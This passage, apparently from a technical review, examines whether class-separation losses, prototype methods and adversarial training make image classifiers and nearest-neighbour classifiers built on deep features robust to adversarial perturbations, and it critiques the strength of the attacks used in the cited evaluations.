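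## Does training a neural network to keep classes apart make it robust?

A neural encoder can transform inputs nonlinearly, which a Mahalanobis distance can't, so it can separate classes that overlap badly in pixel space. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how data affect robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) describe adversarial pruning and robust 1-NN, then write that "a more effective strategy" for non-parametric classifiers is to enforce separation in the latent representations.

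That sentence, which appears in the July and October 2023 versions of the survey, may be a slip. In the March 2023 version, Xiong and colleagues introduce the same work as a way to make deep neural networks more robust, which fits the evidence better. The main studies they cite compared neural networks with each other. Those comparisons can support the claim that one training loss makes a network more robust than another, but not that latent separation works better than pruning the data of a 1-NN classifier.

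The survey also mixes up distances between inputs and distances between their latent representations. Xiong and colleagues explain that a large distance between classes forces an attacker to make a large change. This is true of input distances, but for latent distances the change needed also depends on the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

### Pulling each class towards a prototype

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, blame adversarial examples mainly on different classes lying close together in feature space. They give each class j a prototype w_j, a point in feature space that training adjusts along with the network. For an image with features f and label y, in a problem with K classes, their separation loss is

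‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ over j ≠ y of ( ‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖ )

The first term pulls the features towards their own prototype. The remaining terms push the features away from the other prototypes and the prototypes away from each other. Mustafa and colleagues add these terms to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which falls as the network gives the correct class a higher probability.

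The trained network can classify an image by its nearest prototype, which amounts to 1-NN with one stored point per class. Unlike in standard 1-NN, the number of stored points doesn't grow with the training data. Mustafa and colleagues found that an ordinary output layer performed about as well, and they used one in their tests.

Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point within the budget, takes many small fast-gradient-sign steps, and clips the total change to keep it within the budget. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 0.03, applying the loss to the last feature layer alone gave 13.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 20.7% when it was applied at two depths and 27.2% at three. *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites this work as evidence that a distance term on the output alone is not enough. But applying the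 loss only to the first layer left accuracy under attack at 0.01% and cut clean accuracy from 90.8% to 74.3%.

The full method uses three depths. The next table shows accuracy under PGD, in per cent, for five image data sets, including SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). In the last column, the network was also trained on examples made with PGD.

| Data set | L-infinity budget | Cross-entropy only | With separation loss | With separation loss and adversarial training |
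|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0 | 19.9 | 39.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.0 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 0.2 | 25.9 | 36.1 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 9.6 | 33.7 | 47.7 |

The separation loss alone changed clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on every data set. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy by several points, so this would be a very good trade-off if the figures for accuracy under attack were right.

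Even on these figures, separation alone was less effective than adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues also tested an existing adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at a budget of 0.02, it kept 48.5% accuracy, compared with 39.3% for the separation loss alone and 58.5% for the two methods together.

### Why a wide gap may not help

Mustafa and colleagues give a theoretical argument for their loss. If allowed changes to an image move its features by at most λ, and features from different classes are always more than 2λ apart, then the regions an attacker can reach from different classes don't overlap, so a suitable boundary between them is robust.

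The argument is correct, but λ depends on the encoder. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant L and the perturbation budget is ε, λ can be as large as Lε, so the condition requires the latent gap to exceed 2Lε. The separation loss widens the gap but has no term that limits λ.

Multiplying every feature by ten doesn't change robustness, as explained earlier, but it lowers this loss. Take two classes whose prototypes are 4 apart, and an image whose features exactly match its own prototype. The loss is 0 − (4 + 4) = −8. Multiplying all the features and prototypes by ten lowers it to −80. Other parts of training may limit how large the features grow.

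Fixing the prototypes in place doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose each input is a single number, with class A below 0 and class B above 0, and the encoder is

h(x) = tanh(cx)

which rises from −1 to 1 and does so more steeply when c is larger. Put the class prototypes at −1 and 1. An input at x = 0.1 has a feature of 0.76 when c = 10, and almost exactly 1 when c = 100. Increasing c therefore packs each class tightly around its prototype, as a separation loss is supposed to do. The decision boundary stays at 0 throughout, so the robustness radius at x = 0.1 is still 0.1. The guaranteed radius actually falls, from 0.076 to 0.01, because the encoder's Lipschitz constant is c.

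The pixel-space distance between two images of different classes limits their combined robustness radii, however far apart an encoder puts their features. An encoder can, however, place the boundary well between the classes and stretch the gap evenly. With data at −0.1 and 0.1, the encoder h(x) = 10x puts the features at −1 and 1 with a Lipschitz constant of 10, which guarantees the full radius of 0.1. The steep version of tanh puts the features in almost the same places but guarantees only a tenth of that radius. A loss computed only from the features of training images has nearly the same value for both encoders.

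### Fixing the centres in advance

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* that cross-entropy leaves the features of a class thinly spread, because it depends only on differences between class scores and can keep falling as features move outwards. Adding a term that pulls features towards a learned class centre helps only partly, because the centres move during training and the term competes with cross-entropy.

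They therefore choose the centres before training and never move them. If z is the feature vector of an image with label y, and μ_y is the centre for that label, the loss is simply

½‖z − μ_y‖²

All centres have the same length, C, and are spread so that the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. With ten classes and enough features, the squared distance between any two centres is 2C² × 10/9. Pang and colleagues used C = 10, which puts the centres 14.9 apart. The network can't keep reducing this loss by enlarging its features, because the loss is zero only when the features match the centre for the correct class.

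An image whose features are exactly on their centre has a guaranteed L2 radius of 14.9/(2L), or about 7.5/L. The usual CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.74. To cover all of them, L would have to be below about 4.3, but the loss doesn't impose such a limit.

Earlier theoretical work had shown that learning a robust classifier can take many more examples than learning an accurate one. Pang and colleagues instead appeal to density, arguing that if training packs the features of a class into a small region, there will be enough examples nearby for robust learning. But the attacker changes pixels, and packing the features together adds no images to the empty regions of pixel space around a photograph. The features of an altered photograph still depend on how the encoder behaves in those regions.

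Their CIFAR-10 results are better than this objection might suggest. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Both columns for accuracy under attack use 50 steps of untargeted PGD, which accepts any wrong label. One kind of adversarial training used attacks aimed at a particular wrong class, and the other used untargeted attacks.

| Training | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
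| Cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Cross-entropy plus learned centres | 92.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Fixed centres, random directions | 92.3 | 18.4 | 11.6 |
| Fixed centres, maximally spread | 92.7 | 24.8 | 17.5 |
| Targeted adversarial training, cross-entropy | 83.7 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Targeted adversarial training, fixed centres | 83.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| Untargeted adversarial training, cross-entropy | 80.9 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
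| Untargeted adversarial training, fixed centres | 81.8 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

At the standard budget, fixed centres alone gave about half the accuracy of adversarial training alone. Adding them to untargeted adversarial training, the stronger of the two baselines, raised accuracy by only 1.1 points.

Results are similar for attacks that search for the smallest successful change. Pang and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which tries to minimise the L2 length of the change. The average length needed was 0.07 for networks trained with cross-entropy and 0.17 for those trained with fixed centres. With adversarial training, it was between 0.63 and 0.68 for cross-entropy and between 0.73 and 0.85 for fixed centres. An average of 0.17 means that at most about a third of the images needed a change longer than 0.5, the usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10.

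Mygdalis and Pitas (2022), in *Hyperspherical class prototypes for adversarial robustness*, enclose each class in a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere in many dimensions. Write a_j for the centre of the hypersphere for class j and R_j for its radius. For an image with features f and label y, their objectives amount to

‖f − a_y‖ small and no more than R_y, with ‖f − a_j‖ large for every other class j

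The boundary gives each class a definite region, whereas Pang and colleagues' loss specifies only a centre. Mygdalis and Pitas report much greater robustness to white-box attacks with no loss of clean accuracy. Xiong and colleagues report that the method had higher clean and robust accuracy than Mustafa and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. However, the radius R_y is measured in feature space, so the objection about stretching applies to this method too.

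### How strong were the attacks?

All these accuracies under attack are upper limits, and the attacker's choice of loss can matter as much as the number of steps. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single new strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that an attacker has to tailor the attack to each defence by hand.

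Gradient masking is a common cause of misleading results. It occurs when a defence leaves the decision boundary close to the image but makes the gradient useless for finding it. The tanh encoder does this. When c = 100, the slope at x = 0.1 is less than a millionth. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although a step of just over 0.1 would change the label. A loss that packs features tightly around fixed points may encourage similar flatness.

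Mustafa and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found none of the usual signs. Many-step attacks were stronger than one-step attacks, white-box attacks were stronger than attacks crafted on another network, and accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew. They also tried an adaptive attack that added the separation loss to the attacker's objective. On CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under attack from 27.2% to only 27.1% for the network trained with the separation loss alone, and from 46.7% to 44.8% for the one that also used adversarial training.

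These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but passing them doesn't establish that the evaluation is good. The PGD attack behind the main results took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget ε, so it can move a pixel by at most ε from its random starting value, although the allowed range is 2ε wide. If the pixel starts near the bottom of the range and the most damaging value is at the top, the attack can't reach that value.

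The clean accuracies raise another doubt. On CIFAR-10, adding adversarial training to Mustafa and colleagues' method raised clean accuracy from 90.5% to 91.9%, whereas in Pang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training with cross-entropy lowered it by 9 to 12 points. The separation loss might have prevented the usual drop, but weak attacks during training would also explain the difference, because the network would need to change little to resist them.

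Pang and colleagues used a more demanding test, with up to 200 attack steps and several random restarts. They also replaced the attacker's usual cross-entropy objective with their own loss. For the network with fixed centres and no adversarial training, increasing the attack from 10 steps to 50 lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 24.8%, and further steps made little difference.

But more steps can't fix a poor objective. Their untargeted attack is meant to increase ½‖z − μ_y‖², half the squared distance between the features z and the correct class's centre μ_y. The gradient with respect to the features is z − μ_y, which is zero when the features sit on the centre, so it is smallest on the images that training has fitted best. The attack may also push the features away from *every* centre, which increases the loss without changing the label.

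A better objective would compare the right centre with a wrong one, μ_t. Because all centres have the same length,

½‖z − μ_y‖² − ½‖z − μ_t‖² = z · (μ_t − μ_y)

The gradient of this expression is μ_t − μ_y, which always points from the correct class's centre towards the wrong one's and never vanishes. The attacker can try all nine wrong classes and keep any attack that succeeds.

In Pang and colleagues' results, the untargeted attack appears to have missed some adversarial examples. At a budget of 16/255, the network with fixed centres kept 17.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack but only 13.4% under the targeted one. Any image that a targeted attack pushes into a wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so the untargeted attack must have missed adversarial examples for at least 4.1% of the images.

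The discrepancy was larger on CIFAR-100. Ten steps of untargeted PGD left 23.4% accuracy, but SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from many random probes, left only 15.8%. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so the true white-box accuracy was at most 15.8%. On CIFAR-10, SPSA was weaker than PGD, leaving 57% accuracy with 128 probes per step and 37% with 8,192. Pang and colleagues took the narrowing gap between the two attacks as evidence against gradient masking.

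One of the adversarially trained networks also looks odd. With targeted training and fixed centres, doubling the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 53.5% to 45.1%, while the accuracy of the corresponding cross-entropy network fell from 47.8% to 16.0%. Fixed centres might help that much at larger budgets, but with untargeted training they raised accuracy at 16/255 by only 6.2 points, so a stalled attack is a more likely explanation.

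*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which addresses several of these problems. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change; and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Two attacks can give the same accuracy but succeed on different images, so using both can lower the measured accuracy. For example, if each leaves 30% of images correctly labelled but only half of those images are the same, accuracy against both is 15%.

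The original tests do not rule out a true robust accuracy close to zero for the networks that used a separation loss alone. The evidence is stronger for the adversarially trained versions, because adversarial training with ordinary cross-entropy already provides most of their measured robustness. Better attacks could still remove the few points that separation appears to add. Later work has continued to combine the two methods. For example, *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) adds adversarial training to class prototypes.

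### Mixing the classes on purpose

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, got useful results by doing the opposite, and encouraged a network's hidden layers to mix the classes. They measured the mixing, which they call entanglement, with a smoothed version of nearest neighbours. For each example i in a batch, with features x_i, the soft nearest neighbour loss is

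−log [ Σ exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) over other examples j of the same class, divided by the same sum over all other examples ]

averaged over the batch. Apart from the temperature, T, which controls how much distant examples count, the fraction in brackets is the right class's vote share in the smoothed copy of 1-NN described earlier.

In the earlier two-point example with T = 1, the right class gets 95% of the vote and the loss is 0.05. If the two stored points swap distances, the right class gets 5% and the loss is 3.05. The loss is therefore low when classes are well separated and high when they are entangled. A class doesn't have to form a single cluster for the loss to be low. If it starts as two distant groups, both can stay where they are.

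Frosst and colleagues trained networks to minimise cross-entropy at the output while rewarding a high soft nearest neighbour loss in the hidden layers, which mixes the classes there. Average clean accuracy rose from 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST and from 90.25% to 91.06% on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the average over 100 runs rose only from 89.71% to 89.90%. They also ran an automatic search over 64 networks in which the classes could be either separated or mixed, and it converged on strong mixing.

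They think this happens because hidden layers need to find features that several classes share. A layer that detects wheels should respond similarly to cars and lorries, and forcing it to separate them too early may destroy useful information. Rewarding the network for mixing classes also discouraged overfitting. On SVHN, it began to overfit about 5,000 training steps later.

Mixing classes also made unusual inputs easier to recognise. Frosst and colleagues used the deep k-nearest neighbours method, which finds the nearest training examples in every hidden layer and gives a prediction low credibility if their labels differ from it. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN with one-step and many-step gradient attacks. Credibility tracked accuracy more closely in the networks with mixed classes, so a low score was a better warning that the label was wrong. In another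 test, a network trained on SVHN with mixed classes put CIFAR-10 photographs in a separate cluster, while an ordinary network labelled them as digits with high confidence.

Frosst and colleagues explicitly do not claim robustness to adversarial examples. White-box attacks could still change the network's labels, though adversarial examples made for one network were less likely to fool another. An adaptive attacker could also try to evade their detection tests by looking for a change to the input that alters its label and gives it enough neighbours of the wrong class in every layer to keep the credibility high.

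Their comparison of an adversarially trained MNIST network with an ordinary network of the same design is more relevant to class separation as a defence. They measured both networks with the soft nearest neighbour loss at T = 100.

| Layer | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 1.39 | 2.21 |
| Second convolutional layer | 0.75 | 1.97 |
| Fully connected layer | 1.75 | 0.46 |
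| Class scores | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Adversarial training made the two early layers more entangled, although the training objective did not include entanglement. Frosst and colleagues take this as support for mixing classes. But the fully connected layer became much more separated, so adversarial training seems to have delayed separation until a later layer rather than prevented it.

This agrees fairly well with Mustafa and colleagues' layer tests, where separating the classes in the first layer hurt clean accuracy and gave no protection. The evidence from the adversarially trained network comes from only one batch of 128 digits, but it is a reason to doubt that more separation is better at every depth.

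### Collapsing each class to a point

A more recent method takes separation almost as far as it can go. Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding*, add a linear layer just before the output and train with

cross-entropy + γ‖z‖²

where z is the output of the added layer and γ is a large constant. The second term pulls all features towards zero, while cross-entropy keeps the classes distinguishable. The balance between the two squeezes each class into almost a single point, with all the points at about the same distance from zero. In the experiments, each feature took roughly one of two opposite values, so the classes sat at corners of a hypercube.

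Sbailò and Ghiringhelli measured separation by dividing each image's distance from the nearest wrong class centre by its distance from its own class centre. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear function and steps to where that function's label changes. The table gives their averages for CIFAR-10 and includes supervised contrastive learning, a widely used separation loss, for comparison.

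| Training | Separation ratio | DeepFool change, as a share of the image's length | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.9 | 0.013 | 94.5% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 11.2 | 0.028 | 94.6% |
| Point collapse | 299 | 0.586 | 95.0% |
| Point collapse, fewer features | 360 | 0.731 | 94.8% |

Across all the networks the researchers trained, the separation ratio and the DeepFool result had a correlation of 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.985 on CIFAR-100. They attribute the gain in robustness to the gain in separation.

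The DeepFool figures are too large to be believable robustness radii. Subtracting an image from itself is a change of 1.0 on this scale, and it turns every image into the same all-zero input. That input can have only one label, so about nine in ten CIFAR-10 images must change label along the way. An average of 0.731 would mean that an attacker typically has to remove most of the picture.

Sbailò and Ghiringhelli's figure of 0.586 is also implausibly large compared with results from adversarial training. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. If they are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image's L2 length is about 28, and 0.586 of that is a change of about 16. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed a change of less than 1 to fool Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. If Sbailò and Ghiringhelli standardised the pixels before measuring, the change might be about half as large,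 which is still implausible.

The collapse probably made DeepFool overestimate the distance to the boundary. Near the training images, the features hardly change when the pixels do, so a linear approximation puts the boundary very far away. With the encoder tanh(50x), for example, the slope at x = 0.1 is about 0.009 and the feature is close to 1, so DeepFool's first step would be about 1/0.009, or 110, when the boundary is only 0.1 away. That step changes the label, so the attack stops and returns about 110 as the distance. This would also explain the high correlation with the separation ratio, because both the returned distance and the ratio rise as the network becomes flatter around its training images.

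Sbailò and Ghiringhelli also argue that the collapse makes the network Lipschitz continuous and so guarantees a minimum robustness radius. That radius depends on the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. They say both quantities are proportional to the distance of the collapsed points from zero, so the distance cancels and pulling the points closer to zero doesn't improve the guarantee. Having every training image of a class at one point also doesn't determine how steeply the network's output changes between two such points.

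Khan and colleagues' penalty on stretching addresses that steepness more directly but doesn't strictly limit it. For the collapsed networks, a useful first test would be the straight-line attack described earlier for 1-NN, aimed at correctly labelled images of other classes. Flat gradients can't disrupt this attack, and the shortest distance it finds is an upper limit on the attacked image's robustness radius.

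## Does adversarial training of the network protect a nearest-neighbour classifier built on it?

A separation loss depends only on the features of the training images, so it ignores what happens when an attacker changes those images. Adversarial training makes that part of the objective. Madry and colleagues gave it its standard form, which Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, describe as a saddle-point problem:

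minimise over θ: the average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + v), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, while the defender's outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, PGD approximates the worst changes, and training then updates the weights once. The next batch needs new attacks because the weights have changed. With seven attack steps, each update takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

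The two-point example from metric learning shows how adversarial training affects a network. One class had a point at (−1, −0.05) and the other at (1, 0.05), and a separation objective could favour stretching the second feature a hundredfold. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can swap the two points' values for that feature. A network that relies on it therefore has a high loss on attacked inputs, so adversarial training pushes the network towards the first feature, which the attacker can barely affect.

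PGD only approximates the inner maximum, however. If the training attack is weak, the network may learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust.

The defender builds a nearest-neighbour classifier on the adversarially trained network by freezing its weights and using the layers up to a chosen one as the encoder for k-NN. The usual alternative is the network's final softmax layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and turns these sums into probabilities.

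Adversarial training protects the network's softmax output, but it may not protect k-NN, which compares distances between features. Suppose the final layer uses only the first of two features. The training loss then doesn't depend on the second, and an attacker may be able to change it a lot. If an attacked image has features (1, 5), a stored image of the right class is at (1, 0) and one of the wrong class is at (−1, 5), softmax still gives the right label. 1-NN gives the wrong one, because the attacked image is 5 away from the right-class image and only 2 away from the wrong-class image. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether k-NN inherits the network's robustness.

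### Voting in every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), by Papernot and McDaniel, was the first well-known combination of k-NN with a deep network, and it used no adversarial training. It takes a network trained in any standard way and changes only how it makes predictions. The method labels an image with the class that has the largest total share of the nearest neighbours over several layers. It also produces credibility scores through a calibration step called conformal prediction, and Frosst and colleagues used it for these scores.

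On MNIST, this raised accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method from 27.1% to 54.9%. That attack targets the network's output and ignores the neighbours. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) introduced an attack that targets the neighbours' vote, using gradient descent on a smooth approximation of it. With an L-infinity budget of 0.2, this attack cut Deep k-NN's accuracy on MNIST to 17.44%, and it outperformed Papernot and McDaniel's own adaptive attack.

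When a classifier votes across several layers, an attacker can target them all in a single optimization. In their 2020 attack, Sitawarin and Wagner add up the objective over all the layers and follow the gradient of the total. They choose the guide images once, from the first layer, and recalculate only the distance to the k-th neighbour for each layer.

An attacker may not need to tailor an attack to a nearest-neighbour classifier built on an ordinary encoder, because the encoder amplifies the attacker's change before the neighbours vote. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, ran ten steps of PGD against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell to 0.06% both for the network and for Deep k-NN on two of its middle layers. When they tested one layer at a time, clean accuracy rose with depth while accuracy under attack dropped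 sharply.

### Three ways to train the encoder

*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) kept the classifier fixed and varied the encoder. The classifier used k = 75 and Euclidean distance, and for MNIST its features came from the encoder's third convolutional layer. The table gives the average L2 change to an image needed to change the predicted label. The last column gives the largest factor by which the encoder stretches a tiny change to an image, averaged over a thousand test digits.

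| MNIST encoder | Clean accuracy with k-NN | Change needed, softmax | Change needed, k-NN | Local stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 1.47 | 2.11 | 26.2 |
| Soft nearest neighbour loss | 99.4% | 1.25 | 1.71 | 37.8 |
| L2 adversarial training | 97.3% | 2.91 | 3.04 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder | 95.1% | – | 3.07 | 1.5 |
| None (raw pixels) | 94.6% | – | 3.14 | 1 |

The headline figure of 3.07 for MNIST comes from the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and is trained without labels or attacks. The autoencoder hardly improves on k-NN on raw pixels, which took slightly larger changes to fool and had nearly the same clean accuracy. The adversarially trained encoder is more useful, because it gave almost the same figure with about half as many errors on clean digits.

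The second and third rows come close to a direct comparison of class separation with adversarial training. Frosst and colleagues had used the soft nearest neighbour loss to mix classes in the hidden layers. Sitawarin and Wagner tried using it both to mix classes and to separate them, and reported the best setting, which was separation. The resulting encoder had the highest clean accuracy and was the easiest to attack.

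The stretch factors suggest why. The separation loss made the encoder stretch small changes more than ordinary training did, while adversarial training cut the stretch by a factor of 15. The margin bound predicts this failure when a loss widens the gap without limiting the Lipschitz constant. Both methods did pack the data more tightly. Sitawarin and Wagner also estimated the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data spread out around an image, and found 8.5 for the ordinary encoder, 7.0 with the separation loss and 6.5 with adversarial training.

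The comparison covers one separation loss on one easy data set. It also uses a heuristic attack, so all the k-NN figures are upper limits. But the true figure for the separated encoder cannot exceed 1.71, so the order would reverse only if the true figure for the adversarially trained encoder were little more than half its measured value.

On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and Wagner used a 20-layer residual network. With adversarial training, fooling the network alone took an average change of 1.24 to the input, and fooling k-NN on its features took 2.30. With changes limited to 1.5, accuracy was 27% for softmax and 52% for k-NN, so a few very large values can't explain the difference in averages. Clean accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. With ordinary training, adding k-NN instead lowered the average change from 0.21 to 0.14.

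### Did the gain survive better attacks?

The doubling on CIFAR-10 compares two classifiers under two different attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner attacked softmax with the well-established Carlini–Wagner method and k-NN with their own heuristic. The heuristic moves an image's features towards a nearby group of training images from another class, and they acknowledged that it probably doesn't find the smallest changes that fool k-NN. If it misses small changes more often than the Carlini–Wagner attack does, k-NN will look more robust than softmax even if it isn't.

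The MNIST results show that the heuristic attack can overstate robustness. It performed poorly against an encoder trained on L-infinity attacks, which made k-NN look extremely robust. A boundary attack, which uses only the output labels, found changes averaging about 2.0 on the first hundred digits. On the autoencoder and the L2-trained encoder, the boundary attack did no better than the heuristic, which gives some support to the figures in the table above. The paper reports no such check for CIFAR-10.

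The 2020 attack described earlier removed the advantage of k-NN on the features of an adversarially trained MNIST network. That setting is very similar to the 2019 one, but the 2019 classifiers themselves were not retested.

For CIFAR-10, the most relevant evidence comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, who developed a stronger attack on Deep k-NN. ASK stands for adversarial soft k-nearest neighbours. For an attacked image with true label y, the loss is

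−log [ S_y / (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_C) ]

where C is the number of classes and S_c measures how similar the image's features are to those of its K nearest training images in class c. The loss is small when the image's closest neighbours all belong to its own class. The attacker changes the pixels to increase it, with the same sign steps and clipping as PGD.

In tests on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and k = 5, k-NN on the third block of layers kept 60.7% accuracy under the 2019 heuristic and 35.1% under the ASK attack. On the fourth block, it kept 50.8% and 36.7%. Sitawarin and Wagner's experiment used a different norm and network, so these results can't be used to correct the 2.30 figure. They show that the same kind of attack can miss many adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, so a gain measured with that attack alone is weak evidence of robustness.

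k-NN does keep some advantage in the ASK experiments. Softmax on the same network had 31.7% accuracy under PGD, while k-NN voting over both middle blocks had 41.0% under the ASK attack. A plausible reason is that earlier layers have had less chance to amplify the change. The middle layers of such a network are less accurate on clean images, though. Wang, Chen and Hero used the same network design, the same two blocks and the same training budget, and measured a clean accuracy of 79.9% for k-NN and 85.6% for softmax.

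### A guarantee without adversarial training

Sitawarin and Wagner also built a version with a provable robustness radius, using an autoencoder whose layers can't increase distances. Because the encoder has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin bound for 1-NN in feature space also holds in pixel space. They trained the encoder both to reproduce its input and to push each image's nearest neighbour from another class away, up to a limit. A separation loss makes more sense here than in an ordinary network, because the encoder can't increase the separation just by scaling up all the features.

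The guaranteed radius was still largest with no encoder. It averaged 0.96 on raw MNIST pixels, 0.86 after the first layer and 0.39 at the narrowest layer, while clean accuracy rose only from 96.8% to 97.5%. The layers could shrink distances but not stretch them, and they shrank the margin between classes. The heuristic attack on the first-layer version needed an average change of 1.82, so the true average radius lies between 0.86 and 1.82.

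### Training against attacks on the neighbours

The ASK defence trains the network on a loss that involves neighbours, which is the obvious remedy if the standard training loss protects the wrong quantity for k-NN. It makes two attacked copies of each image, one to raise the usual cross-entropy loss and one to raise the ASK loss, and trains the network to reduce both losses. The ASK loss pulls the attacked image towards its own class and away from the others, so it is a class-separation loss computed on attacked images.

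Wang and colleagues compared this with plain adversarial training and with adversarial training plus the soft nearest neighbour loss. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, under the ASK attack for k-NN and the PGD attack for softmax.

| Training | k-NN, block 3 | k-NN, block 4 | k-NN, both | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 35.1 | 36.7 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
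| With soft nearest neighbour loss | 38.3 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 30.9 |
| ASK defence | 42.7 | 43.6 | 45.9 | 40.4 |

The ASK defence beat plain adversarial training by at least 6.9 points on single blocks, and by 4.9 points when votes from both blocks were combined. The abstract also reports a gain of at least 3.5 points on Imagenette, which it calls "ImageNet" although the data set has only ten of ImageNet's thousand classes. With both blocks, the gain on Imagenette was 1.3 points.

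Some of this improvement may come from a weak baseline. The plain network was trained on attacks of up to 4/255 and tested on attacks twice that size, while the ASK defence was also trained on the attack used in the test. When the baseline was instead TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, adding the ASK term raised accuracy at 8/255 by only 0.7 points in block 3, but by 6.3 points in block 4.

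The soft nearest neighbour row is the closest test here of adding ordinary separation, but *ASK* doesn't specify whether the loss separated the classes or, as in Frosst and colleagues' work, mixed them. The loss's effect also depended heavily on the attack. In block 4, compared with plain adversarial training, it raised accuracy by 14.5 points under the 2019 heuristic but lowered it by more than 9 under Li and colleagues' AdvKNN attack. These were the weaker two of the three attacks, and testing with only one of them could have made the loss look either clearly helpful or clearly harmful. Under the most damaging attack for each network, accuracy was 41.2% with the extra loss and 36.7% without it.

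Before the ASK attack, the 50 nearest neighbours all had the same label for 87% of the images that withstood it, but for only 23% of the images that it caused the classifier to mislabel. This fits the basic account of 1-NN, in which an image's robustness depends on how deep inside its own class it lies.

### Storing attacked examples as well

Wang, Chen and Hero, who were also part of the ASK team, combined adversarial training of the encoder with augmentation of the stored data. Their method attacks every stored image once with PGD, then keeps the originals and the attacked copies as two separate sets. In each layer, k-NN votes once with each set, and the set whose neighbours are closer gets more weight. If the attacked neighbours are at distance 1 and the clean ones at distance 2, the attacked set gets

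e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73

of the weight.

They also tested each half of the method alone, which shows where the robustness came from. The figures are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Encoder | Stored examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Originals | 91.8% | 0.06% |
| Ordinary | Originals and attacked copies | 86.0% | 13.1% |
| Adversarially trained | Originals | 79.9% | 46.7% |
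| Adversarially trained | Originals and attacked copies | 78.4% | 50.5% |

Adversarial training of the encoder added 46.6 points, and then storing attacked copies added another 3.8. This is the clearest evidence that the two methods called "adversarial training" differ greatly in how much they help.

Attacked copies usually harmed 1-NN on raw inputs because each one had its own cell just across the original boundary. Here several neighbours vote, and an adversarially trained encoder places a copy fairly close to its original, so the copy is less likely to end up deep among images of another class. The team had to use a much smaller perturbation budget, 2/255, to make copies for the ordinary encoder, because it can't extract useful features from heavily attacked images.

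The attack in all four rows was ten-step PGD on the network's own loss, so it was designed to fool the network rather than k-NN. In the ASK experiments, k-NN on a similar adversarially trained network was 39% to 41% accurate under an attack tailored to k-NN, depending on the distance measure, compared with 46.7% here. That difference is larger than the 3.8-point gain attributed to the stored copies, so a tailored attack could easily remove that gain, but it couldn't plausibly remove the benefit of training the encoder.

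### Adding separation to adversarial training

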